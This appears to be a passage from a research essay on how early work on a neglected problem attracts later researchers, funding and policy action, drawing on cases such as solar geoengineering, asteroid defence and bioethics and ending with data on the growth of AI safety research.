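Researchers can know about a problem for decades and still avoid it. One example is solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually by putting sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko suggested this in the 1970s, the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 showed that such particles cool the Earth, and a US National Academy of Sciences report discussed the option in 1992. Yet few climate scientists worked on it. Many feared that even discussing it would weaken the case for cutting emissions.

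In August 2006 Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay in the journal *Climatic Change* calling for research on the technique. He argued that cutting emissions was the better solution but that attempts to do so had largely failed. He also pointed out that cleaning up sulphur pollution saves lives but removes particles that have been masking some of the warming. Some colleagues had urged him not to publish, and the journal printed the essay with several commentaries.

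Scientists often say that the essay broke a taboo, and Crutzen used the phrase himself in a later paper with Mark Lawrence. Research did become more common and more organised. Britain's Royal Society published a major report in 2009, and climate-modelling groups soon agreed on a shared set of simulations to compare results. Money and experiments came much more slowly. Harvard researchers abandoned a planned balloon experiment in 2024 without having released any particles. A large public commitment came only in 2025, nearly two decades after the essay, when Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate.

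It is hard to tell how much of this growth Crutzen caused, because we can't observe what would have happened if he had stayed silent, and nobody has the equivalent of the five matched topics for a single essay. The essay contained little that specialists didn't already know, so its content can't explain much of the growth. Crutzen's standing could, because a young scientist could now propose a study and cite a Nobel laureate in its defence. But rising emissions and better climate models also encouraged this research. Within months of the essay, Tom Wigley, another prominent climate scientist, published a paper in *Science* that combined emissions cuts with the same technique. That was too soon for his work to be a response to the published essay, although Crutzen's argument was already circulating before it appeared in print.

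How much of the growth in solar geoengineering research is due to Crutzen's essay depends on how much later the taboo would otherwise have broken. Suppose that the field grows by 20% a year once it becomes respectable, and that without the essay it would have become respectable three years later. Then at any date during the growth phase the field is 1.2³, or about 1.7, times as large as it would have been, and the essay accounts for roughly 40% of its size. If the delay would have been ten years, the share is about 84%. Both shares shrink once the field reaches its maximum size. The growth rate and the delays are invented, but they show that the same observed growth could be 40% due to the essay or mostly due to it, so the size of a field after a famous essay is weak evidence of the essay's effect.

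### Workability

Fame did less to establish quantum computing than a technical result did. Snodin and Kinniment describe the field's history in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*. A talk by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Richard Feynman raised interest in quantum computing, but the subject remained a niche. The turning point came in 1994, when Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used forms of encryption. This attracted both scientists and the US government. Snodin and Kinniment date the field's establishment to 1996, when the government announced its interest.

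Feynman had made quantum computing respectable, but Shor gave people a reason to work on it and a question to pursue. Solar geoengineering may have needed less to attract researchers, because they could run experiments on climate models they already had. This suggests that an essay by a famous scientist is best at drawing in researchers when a field lacks only respectability.

The breakthrough in DNA nanotechnology, which uses DNA as a material for building tiny structures, took much longer. According to Snodin and Kinniment, Ned Seeman was the field's lone champion for about 20 years. He developed laboratory techniques and basic building patterns, and made impressive structures that had no practical use. By the early 2000s, the tools for making and examining such structures had become good enough for researchers to build DNA walkers, which move along a track, and DNA origami, in which a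 long strand folds into a chosen shape. Many new groups then joined the field.

Few researchers had joined Seeman after his first ten years, so his work would have seemed to have almost no value for attracting attention. Newcomers came later because of what he and others had learned to do, so his results were valuable partly because they drew people in. This partly fits Cotton-Barratt's claim, since it shows that early technical work can bring researchers into a field. It fits his advice less well, because a younger Seeman who shaped his projects to attract attention might have dropped the slow work on techniques that eventually attracted the newcomers. Outside events also helped, including the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which Snodin and Kinniment cite as part of their reason for dating the field's establishment to 2001.

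For a time, researchers knew about the problem of making RNA vaccines, but it looked hopeless. Promising results in the 1990s were followed by deadly side effects in animals, and funders came to see the field as a dead end. Two scientists kept at it for about a decade until, in 2005, they found a way to prevent the extreme inflammation. Companies became interested only then. More publicity in 1998 would probably have attracted few researchers, because nobody could yet solve the problem.

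Cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, looks like a better case for working on attention directly. A few people saw that they could produce it by adapting existing tissue-engineering methods. Jason Matheny led the first influential paper and helped bring about some of the first government-funded research. In 2013 the Google co-founder Sergey Brin paid for a public event to present a prototype burger. The press covered it widely, and private investment grew substantially in the following years. The demonstration could succeed quickly because tissue engineers had already done much of the technical work. Even so, the field took about 60 years to become established after Willem van Eelen, the first person known to have worked on the idea, began in the 1950s.

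The eight fields in the study that became self-sustaining took a median of 18 years to do so, counting from the first purposeful work. The engineering of genetic circuits was the fastest, at five years, and cultured meat was the slowest. A field that takes 18 years would have six years to work as a large field on a problem expected in 24 years, but most of these fields would have become self-sustaining too late for a problem expected in ten.

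Snodin and Kinniment call their explanations speculative and say that they were not experts in these subjects. They wrote their accounts after building a timeline of each field, and a timeline of a successful field tends to make its pioneers look necessary. Their sample includes two fields that never became established: atomically precise manufacturing (molecular nanotechnology) and a programme for reversing ageing by repairing the body's damage. Including these helps, but two is a small number. There may be dozens of people who championed an idea alone for 20 years and attracted nobody, and they are hard to find because they left no field behind.

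### When leaders keep people out

A champion can also discourage other researchers from joining. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied this by looking at what happened after a leading scientist died. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

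After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%, and within five years this increase had fully offset the decline. Most of the extra work came from scientists in other fields, drew on a different body of literature and was especially likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have stayed away earlier because of the prospect of challenging the star, not because the star controlled grants or journals. Even after the star's death, close collaborators could limit entry, particularly in tightly knit subfields or where they influenced funding and publication.

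The design is stronger than a comparison of prizewinners because the date of a death has little to do with whether a subfield is about to take off. The two groups of subfields had also followed similar paths until the deaths. But the study covers established areas of medicine, which already had a leader to challenge. A new problem with four researchers has no such leader, and losing one of them might end the work. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying the findings to sciences organised differently, such as pure mathematics.

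Collaborators' output fell by a fifth, which suggests that a leading scientist supports a lot of work by other people. But the same scientist also seems to hold back about as much work by people outside the circle. Counting students and co-authors therefore overestimates the value of the attention a pioneer attracts, because the count leaves out the researchers who stayed away.

Newcomers may also be less useful than people already in the field. Hill and colleagues examined 1.7 million US patents and 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, and measured how far each departed from its authors' earlier work. According to a Nature Asia press release (2025), the further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. Large moves were associated with fewer citations, more trouble getting published and a lower chance of writing a paper among the most cited 5%. Hill and colleagues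 call this the pivot penalty.

The Covid-19 pandemic shows that a surge of attention doesn't remove the penalty for changing fields. Many scientists switched to studying the disease, and papers about it had a high impact on average because demand for information was so great. But the further authors had moved from their previous field, the less impact their papers had. If a famous essay on a neglected problem attracts many people from distant subjects, counting each as a full researcher probably overstates what the essay achieved.

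These figures can't show that moving causes the drop. Scientists may leave a field because their work there is going badly, and their next papers might have done poorly anywhere. Citations are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Outsiders did write many of the highly cited papers that followed the deaths of leading scientists, perhaps because they entered where they had something to offer, or because a group with a lower average can still produce some of the best work. The penalty is a reason to count recruits from distant fields for less, but it doesn't establish how much less.

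### Funding a change of direction

Most scientists need funding to pursue a new interest, but funding alone does surprisingly little to make them change topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied calls for proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on narrow subjects like brain tumours in children. (The elasticity in his title measures how readily scientists change topics in return for funding, not how later work responds to earlier work.) Each call offered about $2 to 3 million. Myers examined whether scientists applied and how similar each call was to their previous work. He used these choices to estimate how much money would compensate them for changing direction.

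In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary of his own research, Myers (2019) reports that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to accept a 30% change in what she studies, measured by how much a new project differs from her earlier work. Changes of that size are common in his data, but $4 million is far more than any of the NIH's usual grants provide. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, which appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a qualitatively small change at an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funding. Scientists' existing interests mattered much more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1% for similarity to a funding call had roughly 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile.

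Myers also tested whether winning a grant changes what scientists do. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. The fading matters for attention value because the growth model assumes that a field enlarged today stays larger until the deadline. A grant that partly redirects a laboratory's work for five years may have no lasting effect unless someone trained during that time stays with the problem.

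The estimates come from biomedical researchers with laboratories, staff and long specialised training. A mathematician or philosopher can change subjects without replacing equipment, and students have no research programme to give up. Jin and colleagues found that nearly half of the newcomers to prizewinning topics were publishing for the first time, and that the topics grew even though their NIH funding stayed flat. These results are consistent with each other if fields grow mostly through people who haven't yet settled on a subject, or whose current subject is close to the new one. Early work written for graduate students might then recruit more people per dollar than grants for established professors, though neither study tests this directly.

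However, Myers concluded that more productive scientists tend to pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost. A funder who mainly wants good results on a subject may be right to pay for these grants, but could still be wrong to expect recipients to keep working on the problem once the money runs out.

### What this implies for the elasticity

These studies narrow the range of plausible values for the elasticity of later work, but none of them measures it. Measuring it would require adding a small amount of ordinary research to some young fields but not to others, then counting the work in each for decades.

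For mature fields, the elasticity seems close to zero. If every field grew in proportion to its past work, losing a leading contributor should permanently reduce everyone else's output. But in the fields Azoulay and colleagues studied, other scientists' total output rose by about 5% after a leading contributor died. The standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 11%, so a large fall is unlikely. We would expect this result in a field that has reached its ceiling, where people who leave make room for others. The fall in citations around prizewinners in well-known areas is also consistent with this.

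Young fields probably have a higher elasticity. Recognition helped neighbouring papers in obscure areas, and if the historians are right about Seeman and Matheny, each one's work led to much more. But there is no good evidence for an elasticity near 1, which would require growth to be almost entirely self-driven. Better tools and a government initiative would have produced some growth in DNA nanotechnology anyway, as would rising emissions in solar geoengineering. The studies of switching and funding also suggest that some of the researchers early work attracts will do less useful work or leave.

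Even a low elasticity can be enough. In the young field of the earlier example, a year of work needs to draw in only 0.3 of a year of useful later work. But the evidence for large effects comes from prizes and famous authors, and it doesn't show how often ordinary work draws in even that much.

If a topic would have produced 100 papers a year without a prize, and its output after a prize rises evenly to 40% above that level over ten years, it gains about 200 extra papers. Even if the prize caused all of them and each is fully useful, a researcher beginning work on an obscure problem can't count on them, because most work never leads to a prize. If papers can stand in for years of work, and prizes were the only way to attract anyone, her paper would need about a 1 in 670 chance of setting off such an increase to draw in 0.3 of a paper on average. At 1 in 5,000, it would draw in 0.04, and her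 results would be worth more than the attention.

Ordinary papers do recruit in other ways, for instance when a student reads one and writes to its author, and a few such students could easily matter more than the rare prize. Studies of prizes miss this kind of recruitment because it leaves no date from which to measure growth. Another problem with using Crutzen's essay as a model is that its influence rested on decades of work on the atmosphere and a Nobel Prize, though the essay itself may have taken him only weeks to write. Dividing the growth of solar geoengineering by his writing time would make essays look like an extraordinarily quick way to build a field, because it would leave out the years he spent gaining the standing that let other scientists cite his essay in their defence.

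## How early work draws in money and government action

Most of the money for a large field comes from people who had no part in starting it. Foundations and companies provide some of it, but governments have far more to spend, and only governments can pass laws. Early work can bring in these institutions in two ways. In one, a researcher persuades a funder or an official who would otherwise have done nothing. In the other, a disaster or scandal makes officials want to act, and early work affects whom they consult and what they adopt.

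The two routes affect Cotton-Barratt's claim differently. A researcher who persuades a funder by herself can take credit for the funding. When an event creates the demand, some money or some law would probably have come anyway, so she can take little credit for it. She can change what the money funds or what the law says, but only if her results are good enough to use. Policy based on early results still counts as attention value, since it works through other people, but attracting attention is no longer the hard part.

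### Policy windows and the issue-attention cycle

The political scientist John Kingdon described the second route in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after 247 interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy. He thought three things develop more or less separately: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists work on, and political conditions such as the national mood or a change of government. Occasionally they come together and open what he called a policy window, a short period in which a proposal has a real chance of adoption. Officials rarely have time to invent a good proposal once the window is open, so they take one that specialists have already worked out.

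On this theory, work done long before an event can have a large effect, provided someone keeps promoting it and officials find it feasible, affordable and acceptable. The work will seem to have achieved nothing until the window opens.

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, was less hopeful that interest would last. He argued that public concern about most American domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving the problem until they realise what it would cost. Interest then declines, and the problem drops out of view largely unsolved. Experts' warnings therefore have little effect on the public before the event, and advocates have to secure money soon after it. But Downs also thought that agencies and programmes set up during the enthusiastic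 stage usually survive, so a short burst of attention can have lasting effects.

For *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), Peters and Hogwood counted changes in the organisation of the US federal government to test whether government activity rises and falls with public concern. Activity rose and fell in cycles, at different times in different policy areas, and peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. So a proposal that is still a few years from completion when the public becomes alarmed will probably miss the reorganisation.

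### Asteroid impacts

Scientists understood the danger from asteroids well before anyone saw a large impact, so the effect of their work is easier to separate from the effect of events. In 1980 Luis Alvarez, Walter Alvarez, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported in *Science* that a thin layer of clay, formed when the dinosaurs died out, contained far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites, and they concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had hit the Earth and caused the extinction.

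The Alvarez paper made impacts a serious subject, but the first major search for near-Earth asteroids had already begun in 1973, according to The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022). Jan Smit and Jan Hertogen also published iridium measurements from Spain within weeks of the Alvarez paper, so the discovery would probably have come soon even without it. In 1981 NASA, the American space agency, sponsored a workshop in Snowmass, Colorado, on how to find dangerous asteroids and deflect them. The organisers never published its report, and NASA did not fund a sustained search programme for another 17 years.

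Congress began to act after an asteroid passed close to the Earth in 1989. It asked NASA for a study, and in 1992 the study's scientists proposed an international network of telescopes, which nobody built. In March 1993, Carolyn Shoemaker, Gene Shoemaker and David Levy found a comet that Jupiter's gravity had pulled apart. Astronomers worked out that the pieces would hit Jupiter in July 1994, and observers around the world watched through telescopes as the impacts left dark marks, some larger than the Earth.

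A House committee then asked NASA to plan a search for asteroids at least a kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, a short history of the search effort, credits the Jupiter impacts with much of the impetus. It says that Congress set a goal in 1998 of finding 90% of these objects within ten years, while *Digitizing and Automating Near-Earth Object discovery* (2022) gives the year as 1995. Astronomers reached 90% at the end of 2010.

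Early technical work deserves much of the credit for that result. NASA spent only $3 to 5 million a year on the searches, or about $50 million over 12 years. Finding asteroids had been slow manual work until astronomers at several observatories learned to use digital cameras and computers to pick out moving objects. These early results were valuable for their content, and would have been just as valuable if no official had heard of the people who produced them.

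In 2005 Congress set a harder goal of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, but provided no money for this (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). By January 2019 astronomers had found 40%. Large budget increases eventually came, but their timing doesn't track the dates of the laws or the impacts.

| Fiscal year | NASA's planetary defence budget | What the money was linked to |
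|---|---|---|
| 1998–2010 | $3–5 million a year | Searches from the ground |
| 2011 (request) | $20.4 million | Finding asteroids for astronauts to visit |
| 2014 (request) | $40 million | A plan to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | About $150 million | DART, a test of deflection |
| 2023 | $137.8 million | Spacecraft and searches |
| About 2024 | About $200 million | The same, with a space telescope in development |

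SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* attributes the growth in interest to the meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013. The meteor cannot explain the first jump in the budget, which NASA requested in 2010. NASA released the second request only two months after the explosion, but budgets take most of a year to prepare, and NASA justified the request by the plan to capture an asteroid. The meteor may have had more effect on organisation than on budgets. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, link it to NASA's decision in 2016 to make planetary defence a formal responsibility.

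DART, a spacecraft built to crash into an asteroid, got its money partly for local reasons. The laboratory in Maryland that wanted to build it had no other planetary missions coming up, and from 2017 Congress added funds that NASA hadn't requested. In September 2022 the spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 32 minutes, compared with the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope for finding the remaining asteroids, had no such sponsor. It lost several competitions against missions with more scientific appeal, and it moved forward only once planetary defence had its own line in the budget.

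Planetary defence is a much larger field in 2026 than it was in 2010, but it is not secure. *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, describes an office responsible for everything from detection to emergency planning and warns that a shortage of staff and resources could keep NASA from its long-term goals. In early 2025 astronomers briefly gave asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Soon afterwards the Trump administration proposed to cut NASA's science programmes by 47%, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder*. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026, but NASA doesn't plan to launch NEO Surveyor before September 2027, nearly seven years after the deadline in the 2005 law.

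In the fourteen years after the Alvarez paper, science produced a few small searches, a group of experts and a plan that nobody funded. The impacts on Jupiter led Congress to set a goal, and NASA's other interests brought in most of the money. But the science also made the impacts more visible. The comet's discoverers were searching for asteroids and comets when they found it. Without that discovery, astronomers would still have seen the marks on the planet, but they would not have had a year to prepare, and the public could not have followed the collisions as they happened.

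Asteroid scares or impacts prompted concern in 1989, 1994, 2004 and 2013, or about once every eight years. If windows for AI policy opened that often, nearsightedness would matter less because research could be used sooner. Suppose windows open at random at a rate of w per year, and research loses its usefulness at a continuous rate d. On average, research keeps a fraction w/(w + d) of its usefulness until the next window. Cook and Corlouer's guess implies that research loses 4 to 16% of its usefulness a year. With a window every eight years on average, work done today would then keep between about 42 and 75% of its usefulness, far more than if it had to wait 28 years for the AI itself. However, windows for AI policy may not come at the same rate as asteroid scares, and using early results in policy helps with a later problem only if the policy lasts.

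### Bioethics

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, research for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) examined how several young fields grew, looking most closely at bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants and other new treatments in the 1960s, along with scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, raised questions that doctors mostly didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began to work on these questions full time.

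Foundations paid for much of this. The Rockefeller Foundation provided a large part of the initial funding for the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969. The center held workshops and started what became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders had spent $10 million to $20 million by the end of the 1970s.

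When the government set up commissions and courts began to hear cases on medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were the available experts. Early hires at the Kennedy Institute wrote the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects, and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which became a standard textbook. Publishers had seen no market for textbooks because medical schools had never required courses on the subject. Once schools wanted such courses, they taught from *Principles* because it was already available.

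Muehlhauser's figures for what followed come from the historian Robert Baker. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. A 1983 survey of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds found ethics committees in 4.3% of them. That year a presidential commission published a model law for setting up such committees, and by 1985 the share of hospitals with one had reached 60%. The rise is so steep that the two surveys may have covered different kinds of hospital, but nearly all American hospitals now have a committee or something equivalent.

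Baker also compares America with Europe, which had the same new treatments. European medical associations kept their authority over medical ethics and negotiated with governments themselves. In Britain, the National Health Service restricted kidney dialysis to younger patients without involving bioethicists. So new technology was not enough to give bioethicists influence. They also needed the existing experts to stay out of medical ethics, and their early work could not guarantee that.

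Muehlhauser's impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the foundations, though he found this hard to establish and thinks the foundations were lucky. He takes no position on whether the change was good. Early bioethicists tended to be more cautious about new treatments than doctors were, and critics have argued that this did harm. A funder who wanted better medical decisions could count the new committees as a success only if she agreed with what they decided.

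The bioethicists had a short wait for their window, as Congress created the first national commission in 1974, only five years after the Hastings Center opened. A closer parallel to a problem several decades away is neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, which Muehlhauser also studied. In 1947 the economist Friedrich Hayek founded the Mont Pèlerin Society, which cultivated sympathetic academics and journalists rather than trying to win the next election. For two decades, its members developed ideas that most governments rejected. When high inflation and unemployment discredited the prevailing policies in the 1970s, neoliberals had an alternative ready and supporters in positions to carry it out. This fits Kingdon's theory almost exactly. However, Muehlhauser suspects that neoliberals succeeded mainly because their policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could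 afford to support the movement. It may be harder for a field to survive a thirty-year wait if its proposals would cost its natural funders money.

Across his cases, Muehlhauser concluded that most of the obvious ways to build a field have been tried and often work. For academic subjects, these methods are workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, research centres and calls for proposals. Henry Manne used many of them to promote law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions. He raised money for fellowships that helped economists take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows got academic jobs. By 1990, his economics seminars had trained 40% of federal judges.

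Muehlhauser also gives an example of a document that redirected funding without a crisis. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation on why conservative public-interest law firms were failing. He argued that they depended too much on local businesses and should compete with liberals in the universities. Conservative foundations withdrew money from the activities he criticised and funded the ones he recommended. The report's readers already wanted to fund the cause, so it only had to change what they spent money on, which is easier than persuading someone to care about a new problem.

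### Whether early grants attract later money

These histories can't show what would have happened without the early funding. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) provides better evidence by studying US Department of Energy grants of about $150,000 to small companies for testing new technologies. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, about ten on average, without knowing how many grants a separate office will then decide to award. A company just below the cut-off should therefore be much like one just above it, so the difference in their later outcomes is a fair estimate of the grant's effect.

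Winning a grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital (investment in risky young firms) from 10% to 19%, and more than two-thirds of the effect appeared within two years. It also raised the chance of having any revenue from 52% to 63%. The effects were largest for the youngest firms and for newer industries such as solar and wind power. Because each grant raises the chance of getting venture capital by nine percentage points, the government has to make about 11 grants, costing $1.7 million in total, for one more company to attract investors.

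The effect could arise because investors treat a government grant as a sign of quality, or because the company spends the money on work that convinces them. Companies that officials ranked higher did no better afterwards than others that also won or also lost, so winning a grant gave investors no information about quality. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017), the published version, again concluded that a grant's value as a sign of quality probably doesn't explain the effect. The companies seem to have used the money to show that their technology worked. One of them, which was developing a wave-powered generator, won a grant in May 2011 to test its prototype and raised $1.6 million from investors that November.

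This result supports part of Cotton-Barratt's claim, since a small amount of early work did bring in other people's money. But the work attracted that money through its results, and a company that had spent the grant on publicity would probably have had less to show investors. This finding may not apply well to problems that are decades away, because nobody can build a prototype of a safety method for a machine that doesn't exist, and investors want a profit that such work may never make. Howell found no sign that the winners took investment from the losers, but she measured outcomes for individual companies and didn't estimate the programme's effect on total investment in energy companies.

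Larger grants do not always attract more follow-on money. Winners of the first grant could apply for a second one of $1 million. Howell reports in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER review of her research, that the larger grant had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40% of the first-round winners never applied for it, and many of them already had venture capital. Among larger companies that won many grants, public money seemed to replace private investment. Early funders may therefore attract the most follow-on money by giving small grants to newcomers.

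Howell and three colleagues later found that the effect of winning a competition also depends on its design. When the US Air Force let companies propose whatever they thought it might need, winning made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology and investors more likely to back the company. Winning a competition on a narrowly specified topic had no measurable effect on either.

### How long policy wins last

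The value of an early law or programme depends on how long it stays in force and whether someone would have passed it later anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected the later history of more than 800 US state policies that voters had approved or rejected since 1900, all by votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. According to the summary of his result in Stanford IRISS's *Zach Freitas-Groff*, policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and 100 years later than those that narrowly failed. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had failed.

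A steady gap of 40 points means that winning a close vote adds about 40 years of the policy, on average, over the first century. Charities that evaluate political campaigns have often assumed about five years. Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention once the campaign is over, and few bother to reopen the issue. He found little sign that policies create their own support or that voters change their minds. The decline in interest that Downs described can therefore protect a policy that has already passed. Policies were less persistent on issues that attracted more public interest.

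In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied local votes on preserving land and stressed how often campaigners recover from a defeat. Places that narrowly rejected a proposal later passed about 0.28 more such proposals than places that had narrowly approved one. But about 72% of the initial difference remained, so the two studies disagree less than they first seem to. In Freitas-Groff's smaller sample of bills in Congress, though, bills that failed often passed later in a weaker form, so an early win may affect how strong a law is more than whether it passes.

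These estimates compare policies that were already on the ballot, so they don't directly apply to a researcher whose paper first gives someone the idea for a law. Her effect could be larger than 40 points if nobody else would have proposed the law, but a proposal with little support will probably fail, and then she will have had no effect on the law. Persistence is also a disadvantage if the policy is based on a poor early understanding of the problem, because few people will come back to correct it.

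A law can also last without anyone carrying it out. The asteroid-search goal Congress set in 2005 stayed in force while NASA's search budget hardly changed for five years. Laws seem to last much longer than the effects of the grants Myers studied, but researchers still need a budget every year.

### Which fields get a history

Muehlhauser's finding that the obvious methods often work has the same weakness as Snodin and Kinniment's histories, because most of the fields he studied succeeded. He looked for cases in collections of philanthropic successes, asked colleagues for suggestions and drew on his own knowledge. He then favoured fields that resembled AI risk research in 2016 and had helpful sources on their history. Of the eight fields that Open Philanthropy lists from his report, only cryonics and molecular nanotechnology grew unusually slowly, and even those two are well known.

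Such a sample can be very misleading. Suppose that 100 small fields hold workshops and award fellowships, and ten of them grow. Historians write about eight of those ten and two of the other 90. Anyone who reads all ten histories will see growth follow the workshops and fellowships in 80% of cases, when the true figure is 10%. Even in that 10%, the workshops and fellowships might not have caused the growth, since fields without them might have grown just as often.

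Histories of policy windows have the same problem, since few people study a society that kept a good proposal ready for thirty years and never got to use it. Howell and Freitas-Groff avoided this bias because the Department of Energy kept records of companies it rejected and states keep records of failed referendums. No such record exists for research fields, although a large foundation could compile a partial one by checking what happened to every new field it has funded, including those it later dropped.

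## What caused the growth of AI safety research

In 2015 Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to arrive after the next two decades than during them. Nearly all AI safety research until then was therefore work on a later problem. The field has since grown from a few dozen people to more than a thousand, so it is the most direct test of his claim. But it is a single case, so any estimate of what the early researchers caused has to be based on when the field grew and who joined it.

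### Money, people and papers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) opened in 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. As late as 2014 these two did almost all the work on AI safety, and AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts their combined spending that year at $1.75 million. Spending across the field roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and reached perhaps $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of safety programme. The team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that makes grants to bring people into the field gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which a member of the team wrote. That is about 23 times what the whole field spent in 2016, though not quite all of it went to AI.

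Counts of people are rougher. Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, listed the organisations he could find and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on AI safety. He arrived at about 1,100 people, 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was 400, so the field grew by about 40% a year in between. In 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*, only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI. (80,000 Hours is a charity that gives career advice and recruits for the field itself.)

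McAleese's total of 1,100 people in AI safety is probably too low. He counts the staff of safety organisations, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley objected that many academics do the same work without the label. The researcher's own centre had about 18 technical people on safety, while the list gave it ten. The list may overcount elsewhere, since someone at a Cambridge centre listed with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. But 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time jobs in AI safety. Unless BlueDot taught nine-tenths of the field, either the field has many more than 1,100 people or the two figures are based on different definitions of a job in AI safety.

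McAleese's graphs go back to 2010 and show technical staff growing by 21% a year, but McAleese counts each organisation at the same size in every year since it opened. The graphs therefore include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. The technical total for 2017 comes to 110, which is too high if the whole field had only a few dozen people. Real growth before 2022 must have been faster than the graphs show.

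Paper counts provide a more detailed series, but only from 2019. The three largest machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety, using every paper's title and abstract. The category includes misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced systems, but excludes fairness, truthfulness and general reliability. The category's boundaries are fuzzy, and the count omits reports, workshop papers and blog posts, where much of the early work appeared.

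| Year | Spending | Full-time staff | Safety papers accepted | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | – | – | – |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | – | – | – |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | – | – | – |
| 2017 | – | A few dozen | – | – |
| 2019 | – | – | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | – | – | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | – | – | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | – | 400 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | – | – | 101 | 1.5% |
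| 2024 | – | – | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | – | 1,100 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | – | – | 999 | 8.3% |

The growth of machine learning as a whole explains very little of the growth in AI safety research. If safety had kept its 2019 share of accepted papers, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 40 safety papers instead of 999.

### A book, a conference and a list of problems

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people might be impossible to control once it existed. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book that August. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit, brought AI researchers together with people worried about AI at a conference in Puerto Rico. Musk then gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

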